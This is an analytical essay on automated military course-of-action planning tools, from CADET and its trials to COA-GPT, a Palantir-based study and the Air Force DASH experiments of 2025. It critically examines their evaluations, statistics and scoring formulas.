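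The developers do not report how often officers waived a limit or how many officers they watched, so this is an observation from practice rather than a measurement. It is still credible, because it led them to give up a standard technique. It also fits their general view that when both sides in a war are trying as hard as they can, the solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow. A program that removed every breach would steer plans away from that edge without alerting anyone.

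An officer can decide to attack at a poor ratio of forces, but cannot override a physical limit such as an empty fuel tank. In one display from the paper, a unit's tank ammunition falls from 59 to 31 percent during the plan, and the program colours the cells to show that the unit will run critically low. The commander cannot waive this shortage, although the staff may know that a neighbouring unit has spare ammunition that nobody has entered into the computer.

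The checks caught errors that planners often make. According to Ground and colleagues, planners doing the analysis manually commonly leave resources unused, promise support from units that are out of range, and commit the same resource twice. Users also generally planned single drone flights and overlooked the time for refuelling and maintenance between them. Suppose a drone can fly for five hours, needs an hour to reach its station and an hour to return, and then spends two hours on the ground. It watches the target for three hours in every seven, so continuous coverage takes three drones. A planner who forgets the time on the ground will count three hours in every five and ask for two drones.

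A highlighted breach shows the officer where a decision is needed, but most of the 500 actions carry no highlight. Users could step through the expansion about ten tasks at a time and intervene. They typically did so only a few times, until they trusted the program's conclusions, then let it run to the end. This is desirable in a tool meant to save time, but automation bias could begin this way, because the officer is no longer looking at the steps where the program chooses units and routes. Kott and colleagues did not test whether users who had stopped stepping through still noticed errors.

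### The blind grading

Kott and colleagues took five COAs for brigade attacks from US Army exercises, and the synchronization matrices the exercise staffs had written by hand. They ran the COAs through CADET without adapting its rules to the scenarios. A retired Army officer reviewed the output and changed or deleted 2 to 3 percent of the entries.

To hide where each matrix came from, the experimenters typed up the handwritten ones and prepared every matrix in two styles. One style had standard terms and correct spelling. The other had spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations, which the experimenters kept in the staffs' matrices and added to CADET's. Each of the five scenarios had one staff matrix and one CADET matrix, both in two styles, which made 20 packages.

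Nine judges each graded four randomly assigned packages, no two from the same scenario. The judges were Army and Marine officers ranked from major to colonel, most on active duty, and did not know how the plans were produced. They graded each plan's correctness and completeness from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical quality, and compared the plan with current practice.

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. CADET did better in two of the five scenarios, worse in two, and tied in one. Kott and colleagues correctly call the difference statistically insignificant, but it does not follow that CADET saves time without loss of quality, as they conclude.

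Nine judges with four packages each make 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.7.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.3 points on either side of the observed difference of 0.2, so the results are compatible with CADET's plans being anywhere from 1.5 points worse than the staffs' to 1.1 points better. Most plans received between 2 and 6 points, so a gap of 1.5 would matter a great deal. The experimenters would have needed about 120 gradings for each side to narrow the margin to half a point.

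Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the gradings as independent, although each judge gave four and all 36 concerned the same five battles. The separate grades for correctness and completeness do not enlarge the sample, since they apply to the same plans.

The effect of style was larger than the effect of origin. Kott and colleagues give averages for the undisguised versions, 4.4 for CADET's plans and 3.9 for the staffs'. If each style made up half of the gradings, the averages for the disguised versions follow from the totals:

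| | Tidy, machine-like style | Untidy, handmade style |
|---|---|---|
| CADET's plans | 4.4 | about 4.0 |
| Staffs' plans | about 4.9 | 3.9 |

Correcting the spelling and terms in the staffs' plans apparently raised their grade by a full point, though the content stayed the same. With about nine gradings in each cell, this could be chance. But if tidiness did influence the judges, the comparison of the undisguised versions, in which CADET scores higher, partly measures how neatly the plans were written up.

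The judges also disagreed with each other about the same plans. Some strongly disliked CADET's long, detailed matrices. They believed officers had written them and thought the staff had wasted its time.

The judges assessed how well the staffs and CADET had worked out the details of the same human concepts. Nobody tested the plans in battle, even a simulated one. Kott and Ownby (2005), in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, nevertheless write that such tools, including CADET, had performed as well as a human staff or better. The grading supports the more modest claim that senior officers who did not know the origin of CADET's plans found them roughly as good as ordinary exercise work.

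The evidence on time is stronger, though less precise than it looks. CADET ran for under two minutes and the retired officer worked for about 20, or 0.4 person-hours per plan. Kott and colleagues had no records of the staffs' time, so they relied on people who knew such exercises, who estimated four or five officers for three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. That is a ratio of 40, which Kott and colleagues round up to "almost two orders of magnitude". The ratio leaves out the time for entering the sketch and statement, because they assumed that a future headquarters would receive them in digital form. If the entry took one officer an hour, the ratio would fall to about 11. Elapsed time matters more than person-hours to a staff preparing an attack, and it fell from three or four hours to under half an hour, a saving too large for any plausible error in the estimates to eliminate.

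### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

One retired officer operated CADET in the blind grading. The Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, had meanwhile tried it with groups of officers in an experiment under its fiscal year 2000 programme. There, CADET was part of the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System (ICCES), which Rasch and colleagues describe as several research prototypes "lashed together". One program captured the sketch, a second captured the written statement, and a third merged the two and removed inconsistencies. CADET then worked out the detailed plan.

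Eight majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service and no technical background took part. (The later CADET paper describes two teams of eight, but the original report has eight officers in all.) They spent four hours of the first day learning the system, including how to move files between its parts and avoid crashes. The experimenters then divided them into two groups of four with roughly equal tactical and technical skill.

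On the second day, both groups received the same brigade mission. One planned by hand and the other with ICCES. Each had to produce three COA sketches and statements, and a synchronization matrix for the COA it considered best. On the third day the groups swapped methods and planned a different mission of similar difficulty.

The officers using ICCES edited 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the matrix. Plans made with either method had roughly the same estimated friendly losses and time to complete the mission. Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical validity, because they had too few repetitions and could not control for personalities. They also expected the swap itself to affect the results, since by the third day the groups had practised working together and one had gone a day without using the software.

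Rasch and colleagues take the small number of edits as a sign that the officers agreed with most of the plan. This is doubtful because they also found that the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, even though it followed the format they had used throughout their careers. The matrix was also much larger than usual, which made it hard to navigate. Someone who cannot follow an entry is unlikely to correct it. The share of edits alone cannot distinguish agreement from automation bias or fatigue. The experimenters could have tested for this by planting errors in the matrix and counting how many the officers found.

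Rasch and colleagues suggest that the trouble with the matrix may be that it works well only as shorthand for one's own thinking. Officers who have spent four hours wargaming a plan can look at a cell and remember why the reserve moves at H+2, while officers who receive a finished matrix see only that it moves. If this is right, the manual process gave the staff some of their understanding of the plan as well as the document, and staff who get the document from a tool in 20 seconds must gain that understanding another way. The officers' reactions suggested that animating the plan on a map might help. CADET could already show some movement this way, but nobody tested whether animation solved the problem.

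The officers also asked for a single way to enter the sketch and statement, and wanted changes in the matrix to update the sketch automatically. ICCES had neither feature. When an officer moved an attack in the matrix, the sketch and statement still described the old plan.

Rasch and colleagues write that such a system could shorten COA analysis by several hours. Observers tracked the times, but the report gives no figures for either group. According to the report, entering a COA into the computer might take as long as drawing it by hand, and the time was saved afterwards, when CADET used the digital version. None of the components would have saved time alone.

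### The planners' objections

While building CADET, the developers interviewed experienced military planners about whether such a tool would be useful. Some called tactical planning more an art than a science and dismissed any attempt to automate parts of it. Some thought the tool would greatly help inexperienced planners. Others expected a computer's plans to be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. Kott and colleagues do not say how many planners held each view.

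The objection about art has less force against CADET than against FOX-GA, because the officer still supplies the concept. Officers in the Leavenworth trial could draw any COA they liked, and Rasch and colleagues saw no sign that the computer-assisted plans were less imaginative. That is weak evidence, since they report no measure of imagination and only two planning sessions with the tool. The grading does not bear on the concept, because human planners devised the concept in every graded plan. Some of the art may also lie in the details that CADET fills in. If the enemy had been quiet for too long, an experienced officer might hold back a battery that the rules would use.

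Neither trial tested whether an enemy could predict CADET's plans. To test this, researchers could show several of the plans to officers playing the enemy, ask them to forecast the next one, and compare their accuracy with how well they forecast plans written by a staff. Rasch and colleagues argue that a faster process lets a staff explore more COAs, including unusual ones. That may be true, but the groups at Leavenworth had to deliver three COAs whichever method they used.

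CADET's design also gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Kott and colleagues wanted its plans to match users' expectations and their training in doctrine. An enemy who has studied the same doctrine can expect counter-fire at every passage of lines, and CADET's rules would produce it whenever guns were available. Human staffs follow doctrine too, so CADET's predictability should be judged against theirs, which nobody measured either.

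The planners who expected beginners to benefit most may have been right, but the trials included no beginners. The least experienced officer at Leavenworth had served for 11 years. In the test of Weasel, FOX-GA's sister program, less experienced participants did gain the most, though on a different task.

Rasch and colleagues also worry in their report that the tool might turn soldiers into computer operators, or make a headquarters depend on equipment that fails in combat. A map still works with a hole in it, unlike a computer. The trial gives evidence on the first worry, since four hours of training were enough and the experimenters thought a finished product would need less than one. It did not test the second, which would have required taking the computers away from officers who had grown used to them.

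Both papers state that the experiment dispelled the concerns about creativity. The body of the original report states more cautiously that the experiment offered no evidence for them. The cautious wording is right, because the trial had eight officers and did not directly test the main objections. The trial does count against the idea that planners rejected the tool when they used it. The sceptics in the interviews were judging a proposal, but the officers at Leavenworth had worked with the software for a day and generally did not complain about the quality of its plans.

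### What became of CADET

CADET's early prospects were good. Rasch and colleagues thought the technology ready for deployment in the near future, and imagined officers carrying it on a handheld device. Ground and colleagues considered it "not too far-fetched" that such a tool could provide 80 percent of a solution in a fraction of the usual time. The Army's laboratory at Fort Huachuca connected CADET to an intelligence system to plan the use of intelligence units and wargame enemy COAs. In its Command Post of the Future programme, DARPA combined CADET with FOX-GA, so that FOX-GA would generate COAs and CADET would work out the details.

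In 2006 the Army adopted Command Post of the Future as a regular programme. The fielded system let users share live information and work on it together, and there is no sign that it included CADET. Funding for CADET's development had apparently ended around 2002. By 2005 its main developer, Kott, had moved from BBN Technologies, which owned Carnegie Group, to DARPA.

The research moved to a different problem in 2004, when DARPA began a project called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) to predict enemy actions during a fight. Kott and Ownby present it as an answer to what CADET and similar tools could not do, such as look ahead, detect deception, and allow for fear and error. RAID dealt with infantry fighting irregular forces in cities, whereas CADET's graded scenarios were brigade attacks. Its experiments were also better designed for judging such a tool. Five to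 seven experienced players controlled the enemy, and one or two people with RAID had to match the results of a team of five to seven without it.

Nobody involved has explained on record why the Army did not field CADET widely, so the best clues are in the developers' lists of unsolved problems. CADET was a single-user tool, while a staff is a group of specialists who each work on part of the plan. It had only a minimal interface because its developers expected a larger system to supply one. It saved time only if it received COAs in digital form, and staffs were still drawing on acetate or making slides that a planning program could not interpret. Buying CADET would not have solved these problems for a brigade, which would also have needed the surrounding system.

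CADET would also have been a burden to maintain. The rules for splitting up tasks were the most expensive part of the program to write and maintain, and every new weapon or tactic could require more of them. Officers could add many task types themselves with a point-and-click editor, but not all. No unit had CADET long enough to show whether a busy staff would have kept the library up to date.

These practical obstacles explain the outcome better than hostility from officers does. Parts of the armed forces did accept planning software. US military headquarters regularly used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, introduced in 1991, to check whether plans for moving troops and supplies were logistically feasible.

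More than two decades after the Leavenworth trial, the Army was still developing software for this part of planning. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (July 2026) described the laboratory's current planning aid, COA-GPT, as experimental.

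## COA-GPT: courses of action from a language model

COA-GPT uses a general-purpose language model instead of the developer-written rules that limited the kinds of task CADET could expand. Goecks and Waytowich, who built it at the Army Research Laboratory, describe the system in *COA-GPT* (2024). An officer describes a mission and receives a complete COA within seconds. Like FOX-GA, the program generates the COA rather than only expanding one, because it also devises the scheme of the attack.

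### How a language model writes a plan

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, using a procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Given the words "Task Force Arrow attacks along", a trained model might assign a probability of 70 percent to "axis", 20 percent to "the", and the rest to other words. It selects one, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. The usual design, the transformer, relates each word to all the others, as the Italian Army major Gallitelli explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025). The user's mention of a bridge at the start can therefore affect an order near the end of the text.

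Most such programs select words with some randomness, so the same request can produce different plans. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a plan is possible. CADET had to calculate a march before it could schedule one. A language model may give the correct arrival time, or a wrong one worded just as confidently.

A language model can use facts absent from its training if they are in the prompt, the text it has to continue. Researchers call this in-context learning. The 2024 COA-GPT system supplied military doctrine this way to OpenAI's commercial GPT-4-Turbo, or to GPT-4-Vision when there was an image. Gallitelli, however, describes COA-GPT's models as already trained on military doctrine.

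### From the mission to the orders

COA-GPT works in five steps:

1. A fixed set of instructions casts the model as a commander's assistant, lists the commands it may give, shows the format of a finished plan, and adds the doctrine.
2. The staff supplies the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and map coordinates. It can add a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.
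3. The model returns a name for the COA, a short description of the strategy, and one command for each friendly unit. The software draws these as arrows on a map.
4. The officer comments in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan. The officer can repeat this step.
5. When the commander has approved the plan, the system simulates it and reports the results.

The prompt lists only two permitted commands: move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The sample plan in the prompt also uses a third command that is not on the list. The doctrine is a few sentences that name six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, but give almost no guidance on when to use which. Most of the system's tactical knowledge must therefore come from GPT-4's training.

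The instructions also require the model to explain why its COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five screening tests. The fifth, completeness, becomes a rule that every friendly unit must have a command. Officers in a headquarters use these tests to find faults in a plan, but here the model that wrote the plan also writes the argument that it passes, before anything has calculated distances or losses.

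COA-GPT, as Goecks and Waytowich describe it, runs its simulation as the last step, after the commander has approved a plan, whereas a staff wargames its options before the commander chooses. The order would be easy to change, but in the published version the commander approves a plan based on a map and a paragraph.

### The StarCraft II evaluation of 2024

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game that the laboratory had modified to resemble a ground battle. For example, the game's siege tanks became armour units with altered speed, range and damage. In the scenario, Operation TigerClaw, a task force of 16 units must cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units, and seize an objective on the far side.

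The enemy follows a script. Its ground units move to fixed positions at the three main crossings and open fire when an attacker comes within range, while its one aviation unit flies a set patrol. Like the six enemy plans in FOX-GA, the script never changes in response to the attack.

The evaluation compared COA-GPT with four programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues had trained each program on the same scenario for about 112,000 simulated battles (*Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, 2022). Two of the programs used an automatic curriculum, in which they began with the closing moments of a battle that a human had already fought and started from earlier points as they improved. The other two had to learn the whole battle from the beginning. Within each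 pair, one program received images that showed the terrain, and the other received only numbers such as positions and health.

The researchers tested six versions of COA-GPT, with or without the image and with zero, one, or two human comments. For each version, they generated five COAs and simulated each one ten times, for a total of 50 battles per version.

Without the image or any comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all four trained programs. With the image, it scored about the same. Comments raised the average scores and made them less variable. After one comment, the version with the image also outscored all four trained programs.

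The casualty figures look less favourable. Those below for the trained programs are averages from Waytowich and colleagues, and the human demonstration is the one used for the curriculum.

| Method | Friendly units lost (of 16) | Enemy units destroyed (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 |
| Curriculum, with images | 2.94 | 13.17 |
| Curriculum, figures only | 10.66 | 13.08 |
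| No curriculum, with images | 13.57 | 15.02 |
| No curriculum, figures only | 11.22 | 12.33 |
| COA-GPT, all versions | higher than the trained programs | similar to the trained programs |

Goecks and Waytowich show the casualties from COA-GPT's plans in charts and describe them only in general terms. If the task force really lost more under these plans than under any of the trained programs, it lost more than 13 of its 16 units on average, and a commander would be unlikely to call such an attack successful, regardless of its score.

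The researchers plausibly attribute COA-GPT's losses to its giving each unit one command to follow for the whole battle, while the trained programs could issue new commands throughout. A real tank company would not keep driving into artillery fire to follow a plan made the previous evening, so COA-GPT's losses are probably higher than its plans would cause in a real attack. The comparison is also weak evidence of which makes better plans, because it sets a planner against programs that steer units during the fight.

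The time comparison has a similar weakness. COA-GPT produced plans in seconds, while the trained programs needed 112,000 battles of training, and Goecks and Waytowich add that it can adapt to new forces and terrain without retraining. The advantage is real, but the evaluation used only one scenario and did not test this adaptability. It also did not time a human staff, the comparison that matters to a headquarters.

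### What the two comments contained

The researchers gave the model the same two comments on every COA so that the comparison would be fair. The first was to have both aviation units attack the enemy aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout unit to a bridge called Bobcat and split the remaining non-aviation units into two groups that would advance on the two enemy artillery units.

Together these comments cover all 16 units. Two aviation units attack the enemy aircraft, one scout unit goes to the bridge, and the remaining 13 advance on the guns. The model still had to select the units for each group, but the scheme of the attack now came from a human, so the work had changed from generation to elaboration, in the terms used for CADET.

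This helps to explain the better results. Five plans that follow the same detailed instructions will resemble each other, so their scores should vary less. The improvement also shows that a person who knew the scenario had a good plan for it. The model carried out the corrections, which is useful because a staff can work with a tool that follows instructions. But only the version without comments fairly tests the program's ability to invent plans. The sample for that test is five COAs for each type of input, because simulating a plan ten times shows how much its results vary but doesn't add another plan.

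The evaluation did not test whether COA-GPT can give a commander meaningfully different options. Goecks and Waytowich reproduce a prompt for a single COA, and they report no measure of how much the five COAs differed.

### What the score counted

The score adds 10 points for each friendly unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each that retreats over a bridge it had crossed. Written out, it is

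score = 10 × (crossings − retreats + enemy losses − friendly losses).

A force earns no points for seizing the objective, even though that is the stated purpose of the mission. It could cross the river, win the fight at the bridges and stop there without lowering its score.

The formula also gives equal value to a crossing, an enemy unit and a friendly unit. A plan that sends all 16 units across and destroys 10 enemy units, but loses 10 of its own after they have crossed, scores 160 + 100 − 100 = 160. A plan that sends six units across, destroys 10 enemy units and loses none also scores 60 + 100 = 160. The scores are equal because the 10 points gained when each lost unit crossed a bridge cancel the 10 points deducted for its loss.

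COA-GPT's result depends on these weights. COA-GPT scored higher than the trained programs, although it destroyed about as many enemy units and lost more of its own. If both papers applied the same formula, the extra points must have come from the bridges. A heavier penalty for losses would have reduced COA-GPT's lead or, if heavy enough, reversed the ranking. Setting that penalty is the same kind of judgement as deciding whether six hours are worth forty casualties.

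The score leaves out time, ammunition, civilians, the condition of the bridges, and fuel. The earlier experiment did not penalize fuel use either, and its image-based program with a curriculum moved its tanks almost four times as far as the human demonstrator had. Waytowich and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean higher fuel use.

### Gallitelli's objection to the numbers

Gallitelli compares this way of judging plans to the body count in Vietnam, where US officials under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the figures did not measure whether the enemy was still willing to fight. He cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. He argues that COA-GPT's count of enemy losses could mislead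 in the same way. A plan that destroys the most units may rank above an envelopment that makes most of the fighting unnecessary, and it may damage the force's legitimacy or harm civilians without affecting its score.

Most of the comparison applies rather well to TigerClaw. The simulator's count of destroyed units is exact and isn't distorted by a wish to please superiors, but an exact count can still measure the wrong thing. A plan that avoided the defenders and took the objective without a fight would have missed out on up to 170 points for the enemy units it didn't destroy.

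Gallitelli also objects that the system assumes away the fog of war, the uncertainty about where everyone is and what they intend. The prompt does give the model the exact coordinates of every enemy unit. The system also omits Clausewitz's friction, the accumulation of small mishaps that makes simple things difficult in war. Gallitelli argues that the repeated simulations do not supply it, because they vary the outcome of a fight without introducing a late fuel truck or a misunderstood order.

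Gallitelli's warning about overfitting applies most to the reinforcement-learning programs, which fought the same scripted enemy 112,000 times. A system overfits when it adapts so closely to its training examples that it fails on new ones, and Gallitelli fears COAs that are perfect for the simulated world and useless outside it. GPT-4 was not trained on TigerClaw battles for this experiment. If COA-GPT's plans fit the scenario well, the two comments are the more likely reason, because a person wrote them for that map.

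Gallitelli does not want armies to give up such tools. He expects the tools to produce dozens of COAs where a staff manages two or three, and wants commanders to treat the scores as one input to their judgement. He objects that a precise score can seem more objective than it is. A commander who sees only that one plan scored 160 and another 140 cannot tell that the gap depends on the value someone assigned to a bridge.

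### A commercial platform at battalion level

COA-GPT was tested in a game whose rules could be written into a prompt. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025), a study in Dakota State University's research repository, tried a task closer to a battalion's written planning. In 2024, the US government had asked companies for ways to automate COA development at this level, where automated tools are still hard to introduce on a large scale. The researchers adapted AIP, a commercial platform from the software company Palantir. They fine-tuned a model by continuing its training on manuals and other military documents, whereas COA-GPT only placed excerpts in the prompt. They then tested the application on tactical scenarios that senior military professionals had written.

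COA-GPT produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs, and was difficult to integrate with other systems. Its most notable weakness was in handling graphics, which leaves the planner to draw the boundaries and routes and to notice when the text describes a movement that the terrain does not allow. In 2026, a US brigade commander raised a related objection that language models lack spatial understanding.

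Schroder and colleagues recommend caution and suggest training models specifically for this field and on visual data. Their abstract gives no failure rates, so the study is better evidence that these faults occur than of how often a battalion would meet them. Inconsistency matters particularly for a staff. A model that produces a frontal attack in the morning and an envelopment in the afternoon for the same mission gives the officers two ideas to consider, which may be welcome. But if the second version drops a constraint that the first observed, someone has to check every version from the beginning.

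### The July 2026 trial

Since the StarCraft II experiment, COA-GPT has become a testbed with interchangeable parts, so researchers can try a new AI component without rebuilding the rest. According to DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, the laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, part of the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. The programme manager, Amar Marathe, says a major scientific hurdle is communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team of soldiers and systems.

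In the experiment with the 2024 version, the second comment included map coordinates and the name of a software command, and few commanders would talk to a staff that way. The laboratory addresses this weakness with an interface, built with the company Hyssos Tech, that lets leaders at several levels draw on a shared map. Deep Green was also meant to start from a commander's drawing, and the officers at Fort Leavenworth had asked for a single way to enter their sketch and statement.

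The laboratory still wants to find out how generative AI changes the traditional responsibilities of a planning staff, which new mental skills planners will need, and how best to organize the work. These are sensible questions, and officers' difficulties with CADET's matrices suggest that the first two will be hard to answer. But its list of questions leaves out whether the plans are good and whether officers notice when they are bad.

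The laboratory does not appear to have published measured results from the trial. The DVIDS article came out on the last day of the exercise, too early for an analysis. It repeats the aim of cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds, but gives no times, error rates or soldiers' ratings. It also does not name the language model now in use.

### Whether the older results still hold

GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by 2026, so COA-GPT's score against the trained programs doesn't show what a current model could do. The disappointing result with images may also be out of date. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the TigerClaw evaluation with a 2026 model, although it would be cheap to run.

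The nearest published check on newer models is an oral examination in strategy, not a test of course-of-action generation. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, report that faculty panels gave the college's oral examination to four commercial models in February and March 2026. All four passed. Claude 4.6 averaged 3.98 out of a possible 4.33, and ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. The eight examiners knew they were examining machines, which may have raised or lowered the grades.

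The result makes it hard to argue that language models lack military knowledge, and COA-GPT's few sentences of doctrine would probably matter even less today. But the models still made mistakes. ChatGPT cited an outdated acquisition process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum, and Gemini confused an Army concept with a joint one. An examiner who knows the subject notices such errors at once, but a tired captain may miss a similar one in a fire plan.

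The examination also did not require a COA, which involves placing units and timing routes. Boyce and colleagues cite separate wargaming evidence that commercial models fail at abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely explanation from incomplete information. A staff does this when it tries to work out from a few reports where the enemy's reserve is going. TigerClaw did not test this ability because the model received the enemy's positions.

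A better model will not fix the faults in the 2024 experiment. A 2026 system that earned the maximum score would still have beaten only a scripted enemy, under a formula that leaves out the objective. A stronger planner might even make the formula more misleading, because it would find more ways to score points for things a commander does not care about. A simulator that checks the model's plans could catch impossible marches, but a person would still have to choose the formula's weights.

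Public evidence may also lag behind what armed forces already have. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who work at South Korea's defence ministry, a university and a state defence laboratory, find in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes the maturity of such systems difficult to assess. Few evaluations of a complete system, from mission to plan, are public. The three researchers had to base their own design on open doctrine and published technology. In it, a language model interprets the higher headquarters' plan, and wargaming models suited to each level of command help to develop the COAs. A classified trial may have shown that current models plan well against a thinking enemy, or that they fail badly, but outsiders could not tell which from press releases.

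## The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with other programs but not with officers. In 2025, the US Air Force compared software with people in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, the best program was far faster than the human planners and made far fewer errors.

Most DASH participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight and often have only minutes to decide. Their courses of action are smaller than a brigade's, each dealing with a single problem, such as a target to strike or a damaged air base whose aircraft need somewhere else to land.

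The Air Force took the tasks from its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which divides command and control into 52 decisions, as DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* explains. Battle management accounts for 13 of them, according to the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024). Each experiment in 2025 dealt with one decision, for which software teams wrote microservices, small programs that each do one job and exchange data with others. The Air Force has not named the companies or explained how their programs worked, although its officers' remarks suggest that some used language models.

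### DASH-1: which actions are possible

The first experiment took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. The official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the task, which the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". When something such as an enemy missile launcher or a downed pilot turns up on the battlefield, the program suggests which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and a team of Air Force coders built tools for American and Canadian battle managers.

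The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then similar ones with the new software. Their average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The programs responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force described the programs' errors as on par with human error.

Some of the gain may be due to practice, since the run without software came first. At Fort Leavenworth, the experimenters had two groups swap methods, which partly balances out the effect of practice. Still, practice alone would hardly make anyone seven times faster, so the software probably helped.

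### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

In July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools for "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. A captain who took part told DefenseScoop that this takes people so long because a strike may need one weapon on one aircraft, another on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support, and a data link between them. The scenario also included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities, which Air Force battle managers seldom handle.

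When a task arrived, the software produced a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons. The developers tried their programs in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers, and changed the code in response to the managers' comments.

In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiment, told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action (COAs) in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But he added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

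Claude's example was a program that pairs a target with a weapon that finds it by heat, using an infrared sensor, but doesn't take account of cloud and bad weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* both report this example. Such an error is easy to miss because everything else about the option may be correct. The aircraft may be free, the target within range, and the weapon powerful enough to destroy it. Claude attributed the errors to the two weeks the developers had, and expected a longer project to reduce them.

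The Air Force had published its own account a few days earlier, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, which mentions no unworkable options of this kind. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the experiment, gave DefenseScoop figures similar to hers.

| | Claude's account | The official release and Ohlund |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ten options in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; "sixteen-fold faster" than people |
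| Quantity | About three times as many options | 30 times as many options |
| Quality | Not necessarily viable | Errors about as frequent as human errors |

The two accounts must be measuring different things. A drop from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a factor of 120, and Breaking Defense gets a factor of 400 by comparing the time per option. Ohlund does not define his figure of sixteen, but it may include the time people took to choose from the list.

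The two accounts of quality could both be true. If the human planners also made many errors, a program could match them and still produce many unworkable options. At the same error rate, generating more options leaves more invalid ones to find. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Henley reports that one program's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and that a single correction would have raised this to over 90 percent. If a program with that record offered 300 options, about 90 would be invalid before the correction and fewer than 30 after it. A crew that drew up three options by hand, with the program's error rate before the correction, would have about one invalid option to find.

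### DASH-3: building the whole course of action

The third experiment, in September 2025, came closest to what an army staff would call planning. Six companies and an Air Force team took part again, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The task was to generate a "battle course of action", a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent. In Ohlund's example, a bomber can approach its target from several directions, and each route has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling aircraft, jamming, or strikes on air defences.

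The problems included conducting airstrikes, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The programs had to devise both the alternative courses of action and the support for each.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the programs generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best system's were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of theirs met that standard.

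Viability here is a narrower standard than the five screening tests of Army doctrine. The Air Force has not published a definition. An article in the online defence journal War on the Rocks, which uses the result to argue for smaller staffs, explains viability as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is close to feasibility. The words "tactically valid" suggest that the evaluators also asked whether the plan used its forces sensibly. Nothing indicates that they judged acceptability, so a commander could still be right to refuse a plan they rated viable.

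This may be why one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, sounded less impressed than one would expect from the 97 percent figure. She called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, and though sceptical at first, she trusted the tools more by the end. The officers at Leavenworth had reacted similarly. However, Nguyen's remarks come from a press release, which would be unlikely to quote a participant who disliked the tools.

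### Who judged the plans, and what the humans were up against

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. It has not published who judged them, how many options the judges examined, what rules they applied, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Neat presentation may have raised marks even in CADET's blind grading, and a program's output is usually neater than a plan a person writes in 19 minutes under pressure.

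The Air Force also has not released the other systems' scores. The 97 percent is the best result out of seven, while the 48 percent appears to describe the human planners as a whole. The other six programs may have scored 90 percent or 40 percent. If they scored 40 percent, a headquarters that picked a supplier at random would probably get a tool worse than its own staff. Choosing the best performer is sensible, but the buyer should then test it on new problems, because the winner of a single contest may also have been lucky.

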